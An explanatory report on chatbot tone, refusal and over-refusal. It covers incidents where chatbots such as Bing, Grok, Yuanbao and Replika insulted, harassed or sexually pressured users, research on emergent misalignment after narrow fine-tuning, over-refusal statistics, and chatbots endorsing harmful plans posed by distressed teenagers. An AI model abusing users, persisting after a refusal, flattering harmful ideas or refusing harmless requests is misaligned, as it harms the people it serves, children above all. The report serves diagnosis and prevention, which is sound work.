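# Tone, civility and refusal in AI chatbots, and their effects on users, especially minors

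## What tone, civility and refusal mean in a chatbot

An AI chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language using a large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies offer chatbots as general assistants (such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini), customer-service agents, tutors, and companions that play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. People ask them about homework and taxes, but also about quarrels and grief, so the manner of a reply can matter as much as its accuracy. Chatbots sometimes insult or harass users, help with requests their developers wanted them to refuse, or refuse harmless requests.

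### Content, tone and compliance

Three properties of a chatbot's reply are easy to confuse. Content is what the reply says, including its facts, advice and judgements. Tone is how it addresses the user, such as warmly, coldly, bluntly or mockingly. Compliance is whether it gives the user what he asked for, and a refusal is a reply that doesn't because the people who built or deployed the system don't want it to. Civility is narrower than tone and means treating the user with basic respect, so a reply can be civil even if it is curt or tells the user he is wrong. Candour is a property of content, and means telling the user he is wrong when the evidence supports it and he would rather not hear it.

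Suppose a user types: "Write a text to my manager saying I have flu. I'm fine, I just want Friday off." A chatbot could answer this same request in four ways.

| | Complies | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | "Here you go: 'Hi Dana, I've come down with flu and won't be in on Friday.'" | "I'd rather not tell her you're ill when you aren't. I can write a message asking for Friday off." |
| Rude | "Here's your lie, since a full week is clearly beyond you: 'Hi Dana, I've come down with flu and won't be in on Friday.'" | "No. Grow up and go to work." |

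Reasonable people will disagree about which column is right, because some think a small lie to an employer is the user's own business and others would not want an assistant to write it. The insult is irrelevant to that disagreement. Content can also vary separately. For example, any of the four replies could add that the employer may ask for a doctor's note, which is candid and possibly unwelcome.

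Chatbots often announce one thing and do another, which makes it hard to judge whether a reply complied. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts replies into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance by what each reply delivers. An apology followed by the complete text the user wanted counts as compliance, so an audit that counts phrases like "I can't help with that" will miscount refusals.

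In this report, partial compliance means a reply that gives general, safe information and leaves out the harmful specifics. If a user asks how to open a locked car, an assistant might explain how roadside services handle lockouts and what proof of ownership they require, without describing how to defeat the lock. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) places this kind of reply on a scale from refusal to full compliance: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance, and the full answer. In the paper's version, the reply appears cooperative, stays deliberately vague and contains no statement of refusal. This can mislead users, who may not realise that anything is missing. An assistant can avoid this by saying what it has left out. In September 2025, OpenAI switched its guidance to a related style, "safe completion", which it expected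 to make replies more helpful and transparent, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

Researchers draw the line between partial compliance and refusal in different places, which matters when comparing their figures. Li and colleagues count a reply as partial compliance only if it delivers a recognisable part of what was requested. They count a reply that substitutes safe information as non-compliance with an alternative. They found only 4% partial compliance, but 39% of the refusals they coded came with substantive help of another kind, and Zheng and colleagues would probably have counted some of those as partial compliance.

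Over-refusal is the mistake of turning down a harmless request. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. It is a fault in the content of a reply, though people often mistake it for too much warmth. A dry, formal reply can be sycophantic if it confirms a false belief, and a chatbot can warmly tell someone that his business plan will lose money without being sycophantic.

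### Why a refusal can hurt

Researchers who study conversation have long used the idea of "face" to explain why even a polite refusal can hurt. The sociologist Erving Goffman used the word for the public self-image that a person claims when dealing with others. Face depends on how other people respond in the encounter, so nobody has it permanently. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson later divided it into positive face, the wish to have one's self-image valued, and negative face, the wish to act without being imposed upon ("negative" in the sense of freedom from something). A face-threatening act is anything said or done that goes against either wish.

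Li and colleagues, applying the theory to chatbots, explain that a refusal threatens both kinds of face. It threatens positive face by rejecting what the requester hoped for, and negative face by blocking what the requester was about to do. For the user who wanted Friday off, "I'd rather not" stops the plan and suggests that the request was less ordinary than the user presumably thought.

Whose face is threatened depends on the wording. An apology or a hedge protects the user's face but somewhat threatens the speaker's. Criticism threatens the user's positive face. Even the helpful alternative in the civil refusal above slightly threatens the user's negative face, because it steers him towards something he did not ask for. The reason given also affects who is blamed. "I'm not able to" puts the blame on the speaker, "my guidelines don't allow it" on an outside authority, and "that would be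 wrong" on the person who asked.

Like a refusal, an insult or a lecture attacks the user's positive face, whether or not the reply provides what the user asked for. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI approves a reply that sets out a plan, and marks as a violation one that dwells on the ethical questions the founder should answer first.

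Brown and Levinson presented their theory as universal, but other scholars have disputed that it fits every culture. Li and colleagues coded the text of replies without asking users how they felt, so they could identify where a refusal could hurt, but not how often it does.

### The layers that set a reply's behaviour

No single switch controls tone or refusal. Six layers act on a reply, and different people control them.

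The developer first selects an enormous amount of internet text written by strangers and trains the model on it. The model learns to continue nearly any kind of text, including abuse and quarrels.

The developer next fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, in this case dialogues. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, explains that fine-tuning on conversations fits the model to play one participant, the assistant. The example replies set its default tone, and examples that pair harmful requests with refusals teach it to refuse. The developer controls this layer too, but a business that uses an open-weight model, whose internal parameters anyone can download, can fine-tune it again and change both its default tone and when it refuses.

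In the third layer, the developer trains a separate reward model to score replies, usually from human judgements of which reply is better, and then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that score higher. The raters' tastes, including any taste for flattery, therefore influence how the chatbot replies.

These later stages of training seem to have a lasting effect. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) compared 21 open-weight models and found that patterns of refusal and compliance were similar within a model family across sizes and generations, but differed between families. They take this as a sign that training objectives matter more than the model's architecture. The evidence is only suggestive, because they had few generations per family and the differences between families were not statistically significant.

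The fourth layer is the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation and usually hidden from the user. OpenAI writes "system" messages for its models, and a business building on one of them writes "developer" messages. The user may see neither, and OpenAI notes that the business may not know what the system messages contain. A prompt is far quicker to change than a trained model. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI used a system prompt to make the default personality of its GPT-5.2 Instant model more conversational. Lawfare has noted that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publishes its system prompts.

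The conversation so far also affects the chatbot's answers, and the user mostly controls it. Every message and reply becomes part of the text that the model continues, so an hour of hostile banter can shape the next answer. When a chat grows too long for the model to process, OpenAI cuts the history, preferring to keep the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what was removed. A fact mentioned once at the start, such as the user's age, could be lost.

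Finally, the provider or the deploying business can run separate filters, which are programs outside the model that block a message or a reply. When Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, a filter stopped 2% of the requests and returned only an error. They describe this as in some ways the barest possible refusal, because the model writes nothing. A user who gets only an error doesn't see the tone the business set for its assistant.

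OpenAI resolves conflicts between instructions with a "chain of command" that has five levels of authority, from strongest to weakest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Tone belongs to the weakest level, so context alone can override the default, whereas a user who wants to change the model's default truthfulness must say so explicitly. The model should generally roast a user who asks for it, despite a default against abuse, but it should refuse to help with a bomb even if the user or the business instructs otherwise.

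OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganised the guidance around five values. The revision dropped much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Anthropic similarly distinguishes between itself, the "operators" who build on its models, and end users. A business deploying an assistant on such terms has wide control over tone but much less over the most serious refusals. These documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes.

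### The two opposite errors

An assistant can help when it should not, or refuse when it should help. Al Hasan and Biswas measure each error as a probability:

- Harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe reply | toxic prompt)
- Over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless prompt)

Their examples show that both can be ordinary. When asked why pregnant women should let their partners make decisions for them, DeepSeek-R1-7B gave an organised list of benefits. Llama-3-8B refused that request, but it also refused to help someone plan a website about free speech. When a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, it declined to say anything discriminatory.

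Reducing one error tends to increase the other because a model usually has only the words of a request to go on. Zheng and colleagues built their study on requests that could come from people with harmless or harmful intentions. A request for classic jokes, for example, might come from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from a bigot looking for material to offend people with. If both send the same words, the model either gives the bigot material or refuses the humorist. Stricter training makes a model refuse more of these ambiguous requests, and looser training makes it answer more of them.

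The usual way of teaching models to refuse makes this worse. Harmful requests contain many harmless words and phrasings, and *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to models learning to refuse in response to those as well. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related imbalance in the training updates, which can make models more likely to refuse harmless prompts that look risky. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports that in most safety-trained models, over-refusal increases as resistance to harmful requests improves.

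That is a tendency and not a law. Across their 21 models Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two error rates (r = −0.032). Five of the models, tested on a set of prompts called OR-Bench, show why:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
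| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

In Llama, Falcon and DeepSeek, fewer errors of one kind appear to come with more of the other, but Qwen does well on both measures and Airavata does badly on both. The most likely explanation is that making a given model stricter or looser reduces one kind of error and increases the other, while a model that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can make fewer errors of both kinds. *Addition by Subtraction* offers some support, since its safety method raised over-refusal slightly in one model and left it unchanged or slightly lower in the others. The models in the table are small and well behind today's best, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The harmful-compliance figures are also less reliable than the over-refusal figures, because the two AI judges that scored the replies agreed closely on over-refusal but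 much less on harm.

### Why the user's age matters

Whether a reply is an error depends partly on who receives it, and many chatbot users are minors. An adult who uploads a holiday photo and asks for a roast wants a joke, but a 13-year-old who makes the same request may take the answer as a judgment of her body. Romantic roleplay, strict dieting advice and a promise to keep a secret may also harm a child, even when an adult could ignore them or benefit from them.

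OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets separate rules for users aged 13 to 17 because their developmental needs differ from those of adults. It calls for extra care with self-harm, sexualised roleplay, dangerous activities, body image and requests to hide unsafe behaviour. The American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft, urged more protection for younger users and stressed that children need human contact to develop. Caution has drawbacks at this age too. Under the same rules, the model should not condescend to teenagers, and a 15-year-old who asks a factual question about drugs for a school assignment still needs an answer.

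## Finding out why a chatbot insults or harasses people

When a chatbot insults a customer, the company often has little more than a screenshot to work from. The insult may come from the system prompt, the conversation, the fine-tuning or the internet text the model was first trained on, and each needs a different fix. Rewriting the system prompt, for example, does little about bad fine-tuning data. Past incidents and a few experiments help distinguish these causes, which differ in when the abuse starts, who receives it and whether engineers can reproduce it.

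### Learning from hostile users

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a young American woman. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016), Tay's website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Within hours the account was repeating users' racist posts and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day and blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse the chatbot's "commenting skills".

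Microsoft's statement did not distinguish parroting abuse from learning it. A bot that repeats a slur on request is only parroting, and the person who receives the slur asked for it. If the bot has learned abuse from hostile users, it also starts to abuse people who never typed anything of the kind. This abuse would use the hostile users' vocabulary and get worse as more people talk to the bot.

Today's assistants mostly avoid Tay's fault, since they generally don't change their internal parameters during conversations. But developers still train later versions on material from users, so the same fault could appear more slowly, with a new release. In June 2025 Elon Musk, the owner of the AI company xAI, asked users of his social network X to post "politically incorrect" facts for training its chatbot, Grok. Czopek (2025) found in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the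 replies included claims that second-hand smoke does not exist and that Covid vaccines killed millions.

### Drift in long chats

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chat mode, internally codenamed Sydney, to its Bing search engine. When a user asked for local showings of the new *Avatar* film, Bing replied that the film was not out yet. It gave the date as 12 February 2023 and claimed that the film's December 2022 release was still in the future. As they argued, Bing suggested that the user's phone might have a virus and added, "You have not been a good user", according to screenshots that Fortune (2023) described.

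In a long conversation with an Associated Press reporter, Bing denied its past mistakes and grew more hostile when asked to explain itself. According to NBC DFW, it eventually compared the reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder, and mocked the reporter's height, face and teeth.

In *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, Microsoft traced the problem to sessions of 15 or more questions. Its two explanations were that long chats can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model sometimes reflects the tone people use with it. Microsoft then limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, and cleared the history between sessions, according to *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*.

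The limit makes sense because the model continues a text that includes its own earlier replies. Once it has written one defensive reply, the conversation looks like a quarrel, and the most likely continuation is more quarrelling. Clearing the history removes the quarrel from that text, even if nobody knows what started it.

This explains why hostility continues better than it explains why hostility starts. The *Avatar* argument began with a simple question about cinema times. In November 2022, months before the public launch, a user in India posted a complaint on a Microsoft forum that quoted the bot as writing "I do not care or respect your feedback" (Willison, 2023). Long chats probably amplified a tendency that the model already had.

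To check for drift, an engineer can send the user's last message in a fresh chat. If the reply is civil there but hostile when the full history is restored, the history is at least part of the cause. If drift is the cause, the share of rude replies across many logs should also rise with the number of turns. Capping the number of turns does little harm to a search engine, where Microsoft found that most people had their answer within five exchanges, but it would ruin a tutor or a companion chatbot.

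### Instructions that invite offence

Grok answers posts on X when users tag it. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and wrote that people with Jewish surnames kept turning up in "anti-white" activism, as Czopek reported. In a statement that week, xAI (2025) traced the posts to a software update that added an old set of instructions to the bot's prompt. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and xAI switched the bot off about 16 hours later.

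xAI's engineers then ran "ablations", which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. They blamed three lines:

- Grok was to "tell it like it is" and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "reflect that in your response".
- It was to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating what the post already contained.

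None of these three lines contains an instruction to express hatred, and a marketing team might well approve them all. Together they are much more dangerous. The first permits offence, the second has Grok pattern its reply on the post it is answering, and the third discourages dull or cautious answers. xAI concluded that the lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread.

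The timing fits this account, and xAI reported that no other service using its models was affected. Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* reports that people could still use Grok in its private tab while the public account was frozen. But xAI was investigating itself, and its statement gave no results from the ablations. Another possible cause was a line xAI had added to Grok's public prompt over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. xAI did not blame this line in its statement. It later removed the line from Grok 3's prompt, though Grok 4's contained a version of it, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* noted. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) also reports that some of the Nazi references came without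 any prompting, and copying a user's tone cannot explain those.

When a chatbot's instructions cause abuse, it usually starts abruptly after a change, reaches many unrelated users at once and stops when engineers undo the change. The change can be hard to find. Grok's extra instructions came from code that ran before the bot, so someone checking only the published prompt could have missed them. It is therefore worth keeping a record of the complete text that the model receives.

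### Mirroring the other speaker

Both Microsoft and xAI mentioned a model copying the tone of the people it was answering. In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* (2026), the Lancaster University linguists Tantucci and Culpeper studied this copying. They started from a principle they had proposed for human conversation, that people feel pressure to match the politeness or rudeness they receive.

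They took five real arguments about parking spaces from YouTube videos. At each turn they gave a 2025 version of ChatGPT the transcript so far and asked for "the most plausible response" by a named party to the previous speaker. They then scored the human and the ChatGPT turns with the same formula:

Impoliteness = (2 × impolite constructions) + impolite words + personal targeting + scaled word count

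A construction here is a stock pattern such as "you [insult]", and targeting means using "you". Ignoring length, "idiot" scores 3, adding a swear word before it raises the score to 4, and adding "you" before both raises it to 5.

ChatGPT was less impolite than the humans overall, by about half a point per turn, largely because it swore less. It relied more on sarcasm and insinuation, which appeared in 27% of its turns and 9% of the human ones. When a man threatened violence, the real bystander replied with an obscenity, while ChatGPT, in the bystander's place, replied "real tough guy, aren't you?" This indirect rudeness tended to draw a milder response in both sets of arguments.

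ChatGPT's turns also became ruder as the disputes went on, and by the end they included obscene insults and a threat to scratch someone's car. Tantucci and Culpeper estimate the rise at 0.08 points per turn, or about one point (roughly one extra swear word) every 15 turns. This estimate is uncertain. Its printed range, 0.1 to 0.14, does not contain 0.08. The lower end is probably a misprint for 0.01, in which case the rise is only just distinguishable from zero.

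The university claimed in its press release, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge". The experiment supports a much more modest claim. ChatGPT was writing the next line for an angry motorist, and in a real parking dispute the most plausible next line is often an insult. It was not replying as itself to a rude user. An earlier experiment by Quan and Chen, which Tantucci and Culpeper cite, came closer to that situation. In it, ChatGPT responded to rudeness with less engaged replies but was not openly rude.

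What the Lancaster study does establish is that a model trained to be polite can produce escalating abuse when the text before it is an escalating argument and its task is to continue it. Roleplay sets exactly that task, and so did Grok's instruction to reply like a human in the tone of the post. In a deployed assistant, mirroring should show up as a close match between the rudeness of a reply and the rudeness of the message just before it. Rewriting the user's message politely, with the same request in it, should make the hostility go away. (Drift would survive that change, because the rest of the quarrel is still in the history.)

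### Narrow fine-tuning that spreads

Training a model on something unrelated to abuse can also make it abusive. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes without warning the user. They then asked the models ordinary questions unrelated to programming, and some of the answers were malicious or contemptuous of humans. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow set of bad examples changes a model's behaviour broadly.

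In one control, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, and the effect did not appear. The code was just as unsafe, so the assistant's apparent motive seems to matter more than the content it produces.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises the leading explanation, which involves characters, or personas. The helpful assistant is only one of the many characters that a model has learned to imitate. It would rarely slip a security hole into a customer's program, but a malicious or sarcastic character might. Training the model on examples of insecure code therefore moves it towards that sort of character, and it also picks up the character's other habits, including how the character talks to people.

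Researchers have found traces of this inside models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a pattern of internal activity corresponding to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a model more misaligned and suppressing it made the model less so. A small amount of further training on harmless data, even on unrelated subjects, reversed the change. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four open-weight models before and after harmful fine-tuning. The training had strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those tied to safety and to being an assistant. By turning up single features, they got up to 62% misaligned answers from models that had been well behaved. (Related work uses "persona vectors" to watch for such shifts during training.)

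The persona account may be incomplete. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters apart, which makes its replies erratic whichever character it is playing. Someone investigating an incident can therefore check whether the chatbot is consistently nasty, which would suggest a changed persona, or unpredictable, which would suggest this damage.

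*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* produced the effect in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The paper's best small models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and stayed coherent 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% in earlier work.

Whether a coarse style of speech would have the same effect matters to any business that wants an assistant with some attitude. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The researcher collected the model's factual answers on Wikipedia topics and had another model rewrite them with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two AI reviewers discarded any rewrite that was hostile to the reader or changed the substance, leaving about 2,000 examples.

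The fine-tuned model behaved like a person who swears a lot. It was gruff, less coherent and sometimes selfish, and it had more radical political opinions. When someone wrote that they were bored, it insulted them before offering to help. The author read the 75 replies that an AI judge had rated worst and found only 10 clearly malicious and 2 merely selfish. Models trained on insecure code, by contrast, tend towards behaviour the author calls "cartoonishly evil". A model trained on the clean version of the answers gave no malicious replies.

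This is one blog experiment on one small model, and its results rest mostly on one person's judgement. But the model insulted a user even though reviewers had screened out examples that were hostile to readers. A company that trains a chatbot to swear could therefore find that it also insults users, even if the training examples contain no insults. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* describes a similar experiment, in which a model trained on harmless but scatological answers gave rare harmful replies, such as one expressing a wish to hack into government systems.

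The profanity experiment also shows how a test can exaggerate the problem. The AI judge kept marking down coarse but harmless replies even after the author told it to ignore swearing. In one early run, it gave an excited, profane description of a seed vault 10 out of 100. Anyone who uses a model to count abusive replies should first check that it can distinguish swearing from abuse.

Fine-tuning is the likely cause if the model was not rude beforehand but is now rude in new chats, under a neutral prompt and on subjects far from the training data. The form of the data also seems to matter. Vetter and colleagues found that training on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while training on question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. It therefore makes sense to check sample dialogues in the training data more closely than documents.

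### Outbursts without provocation

Some incidents have no visible trigger. In November 2024 CBS News reported that Google's Gemini had abruptly insulted a graduate student in Michigan and wished him dead while he was using it for coursework about ageing. Google called the reply nonsensical and a breach of its policies, but "nonsensical" is a poor description of a fluent message plainly addressed to a human reader. Kopylova, in a Russian article on why people abuse chatbots, remarks that this case made the news while users' daily cursing at chatbots goes unreported.

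Tencent's Yuanbao, a chatbot built into the Chinese messaging app WeChat, insulted users in two incidents early in 2026. In January, a user asked it to debug and change some code. Twice within two hours it replied with insults, including "Get lost" and "Can't you debug it yourself?", according to The Star's *It's HAL out there*. The user posted screenshots and a screen recording, and said the requests had contained nothing offensive. In February, a man in Xi'an asked for a New Year's Eve picture and kept requesting changes. TechNode reported that Yuanbao eventually replaced the greeting with an obscene insult about his mother.

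Tencent apologised both times. It called the January case "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output" and said its logs ruled out a human author, which some people had suspected. It attributed the February case to abnormal output in multi-turn conversations.

An abusive reply is almost certainly "low-probability", but with enough users such replies can still occur every day. A chatbot usually picks each word at random from the likely candidates, so very unlikely replies occasionally appear. If users send 50 million messages a day and one reply in 10 million is abusive, about five people will receive an abusive reply each day, but a test of 10,000 messages will almost certainly find none.

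But a low probability does not explain why the anomaly was an insult rather than, say, a recipe or a string of symbols. Tencent has not identified what made the model likely enough to produce abuse, whether the two incidents had the same cause, or why the second happened weeks after it had promised to prevent similar ones. One plausible guess is that the abuse arose because both users were asking for repeated corrections. People in many online forum threads respond to such requests with similar irritation, and a model trained on those threads may occasionally do the same. This would make the incidents a mild form of drift, but no published evidence confirms this explanation.

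Investigators mostly diagnose a residual fault in the model by ruling out other causes. In such cases, the prompt has not changed, the user was polite, and replaying the identical conversation nearly always gives a normal reply.

### Companion chatbots that make sexual advances

Unwanted sexual messages from companion chatbots are a different kind of problem, because they are often close to what the product was built to do. Namvarpour and colleagues (2025) studied Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner. Of 35,105 negative Google Play Store reviews, 800 (2.3%) described sexual harassment by the chatbot. In about 22% of those, the chatbot persisted after the user had set a limit. About 13% mentioned unwanted exchanges of photos, and about 11% of the reviewers felt the app was using sexual content to sell them a subscription. Many had wanted a friend or emotional support, not a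 romance.

Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users, gathered from an online Replika community, and sorted the chatbot's harmful behaviour into six types. Harassment and violence was the largest, at about 34% of the harmful behaviour they recorded, and verbal abuse and hate made up about 9%. The taxonomy also separates a chatbot that does the harm itself from one that goes along with something harmful the user started. The 34% may therefore include violent roleplay that the user began, which is not harassment of the user.

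Neither study shows how many Replika users are harassed, because people who leave bad reviews are not typical customers and people tend to share the conversations they find striking. The reviews are still good evidence about the cause. Many users received uninvited advances, the advances continued after a refusal, and some appeared alongside paid features. That pattern points more to how the company designed and trained the product than to a chance fault or the individual user. A developer can test for this behavior by having testers say they want only friendship and then counting how often the chatbot returns to sex.

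### Swearing that is not aimed at anyone

Searching logs for bad language can badly mislead, though it is an obvious way to look for abuse. In November 2026 the testing company Vals AI searched 200,353 runs by 102 models for swear words and found them in runs by 14 of the models. A run is one attempt by a model to complete a task on its own, which may take hundreds of steps. According to Vals AI's *Who Else Gives a F\*ck?* (2026), swear words appeared in 8.2% of runs by MiMo V2.6 Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, the highest rate of any model. They appeared in 133 of its 198 runs on a test that involves rebuilding a program without seeing its source code. All 14 models came out in mid-July 2026 or later.

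Most of this swearing was in the models' reasoning, the working notes they write before acting, which most users never see. It tended to appear when a check failed or a model found its own mistake. Excluding Inkling 2 Small, a model Vals AI had studied separately, 33 graded runs contained the strongest swear word. Of these, 29 failed, and none included the word in a message.

The words are about a stubborn bug and are addressed to nobody, so this is not abuse of a user. In terms of face theory, they attack no one's self-image. It would be different if a product showed the reasoning to customers, or if the anger were directed at the person who set the task. In August 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* reported casual swearing in ordinary replies, which is also a matter of style unless it is aimed at the user.

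Swearing is also not very useful as a sign that a model is failing at its task. Vals AI's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) found that 46 of that model's 48 graded runs with the strongest swear word failed. But about 75% of all its runs failed, and 96% of the failed runs did not contain that word. Almost all the swearing occurred in very long runs.

### An order for the investigation

Before changing anything, investigators should save the complete input the model received, along with the model's version and settings, and check the logs to confirm that the model wrote the reply. They should then run the quickest tests first and repeat every test many times, because the same input can produce different replies.

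1. **Prompt.** Compare the full assembled instructions with those in use before the first complaint. Replay the conversation with suspicious lines removed one at a time. Use the original conversation for this, since an instruction to match the user's tone may do no harm until the user is hostile.
2. **Conversation.** Send the last message in a fresh chat, then restore the history piece by piece. Look for where the hostility entered, which could be a message from the user, a document he pasted in or one of the assistant's own replies.
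3. **Fine-tuning data.** Put neutral, unrelated questions to the model as it was before and after fine-tuning. If only the later version is rude, search the examples for contempt, sarcasm and deceit as well as swearing. Retraining on harmless examples may undo the damage.
4. **Base model.** Suspect this when the other three come up clean. Run the original input thousands of times to estimate how rare the outburst is. If n independent runs produce no abuse, the true rate is probably below 3/n, so 10,000 clean runs still leave room for about one abusive reply in 3,300. A business that cannot retrain the model can filter its replies, report the case to the developer or switch to another model.

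## Finding out why a chatbot fails to refuse

A failure to refuse is harder to notice than an insult, because the reply is usually polite and the user got what they wanted. Complaints tend to come later, from a parent or journalist who has read the chat. Five causes account for most cases, and they look different in a transcript.

| Cause | What the transcript usually shows |
|---|---|
| The written rules allowed the reply | An immediate, confident answer without a warning, which the model repeats in fresh chats |
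| The model missed the risk | An ordinary helpful answer to a request that looks harmless without a hint or an earlier message |
| The model gave way under pressure | A refusal or warning, then repeated requests or an emotional appeal, then compliance |
| Safeguards weakened in a long chat | Sound replies early on and unsafe ones many messages later, with no obvious push in between |
| A role or training to please outweighed the rule | A reply in character, or full of praise, that supports a harmful idea |

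A single conversation can involve several of these, since long chats also give users more time to apply pressure.

### Rules that allowed the reply

The first thing to read is the developer's own rules. In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. It defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the document allowed the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". It prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable but allowed admiring remarks about a young child's body. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

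According to the document, the replies its standards allowed were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". That caveat does little good in training, because a contractor who follows such rules will rate a flirtatious reply to a child as acceptable, and a model trained on the contractor's ratings will not learn to refuse. The rules were stricter on some other subjects. They barred Meta AI from giving definitive medical, legal or financial advice with phrases such as "I recommend".

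Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and said those policies already banned sexualised content about children. If so, Meta had two conflicting sets of rules, and the people training its chatbots had the looser one.

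Weeks later, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to engage with teenagers on self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or potentially inappropriate romance. TechBriefly (2025) reported that Meta had previously allowed these subjects when it considered the conversation "appropriate". The chatbots were to direct teenagers to professional help instead. The Decoder (2025) reported that Meta was also limiting teenagers to characters focused on education and creativity. Revised contractor guidelines obtained by Business Insider made it unacceptable to "describe or discuss" a minor in a sexualised way.

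A ban on whole subjects is easy to check, but a chatbot that applied it strictly would also turn away a 15-year-old who asks how to help a friend who self-harms.

Meta has since given parents more oversight. *Meta AI adds additional safety measures* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes alerts to parents when children have chats related to suicide or self-harm. In October 2026, Meta began letting parents see the topics their children raise, but not the conversations, according to *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026). These tools may help a parent notice a problem, but they do not make the chatbot refuse.

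### Risks the model missed

A good rule does not help if the model fails to detect when it applies. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) found that models can respond well when a user mentions suicide explicitly but often miss hints, and may then reply in ways that make the user feel worse.

A small test of therapy and companion chatbots shows the same weakness. For *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers and asked ten chatbots to endorse two bad ideas per teenager. He counted only explicit support as an endorsement.

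| Proposal | Chatbots that endorsed it (of 10) |
|---|---|
| A depressed girl stays in her room for a month, talking only to AI friends | 9 |
| A boy in a manic episode drops out of school | 4 |
| The depressed girl carries out a plan that she describes with a euphemism for suicide | 3 |
| A 14-year-old boy dates a 24-year-old teacher | 3 |
| The 14-year-old takes a knife to school | 1 |
| The boy in a manic episode tries cocaine | 0 |

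Clark gives the total as 19 endorsements out of 60 (32%), though his published results add up to 20. The chatbots did best where the words themselves signalled danger, as with cocaine and knives. They did worst on the month of isolation, which several praised as "mature" or "thoughtful". They had been told that the girl was depressed, had stopped her medication and had cut off her friends, but without those facts the plan sounds like self-care. All ten responded properly to explicit talk of suicide, but three seem not to have understood the euphemism.

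Ryan McBain of RAND, an American research organisation, and his colleagues tested whether chatbots can distinguish levels of risk in questions about suicide. Clinicians rated 30 questions on a five-point scale by how likely an answer was to help someone act on suicidal thoughts. The team asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times, collecting 9,000 replies in total, according to Euronews (2025). None of the three directly answered a question in the highest-risk group, but they did not distinguish well between the lower levels. ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions 78% of the time and low-risk ones 73% of the time, according to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025).

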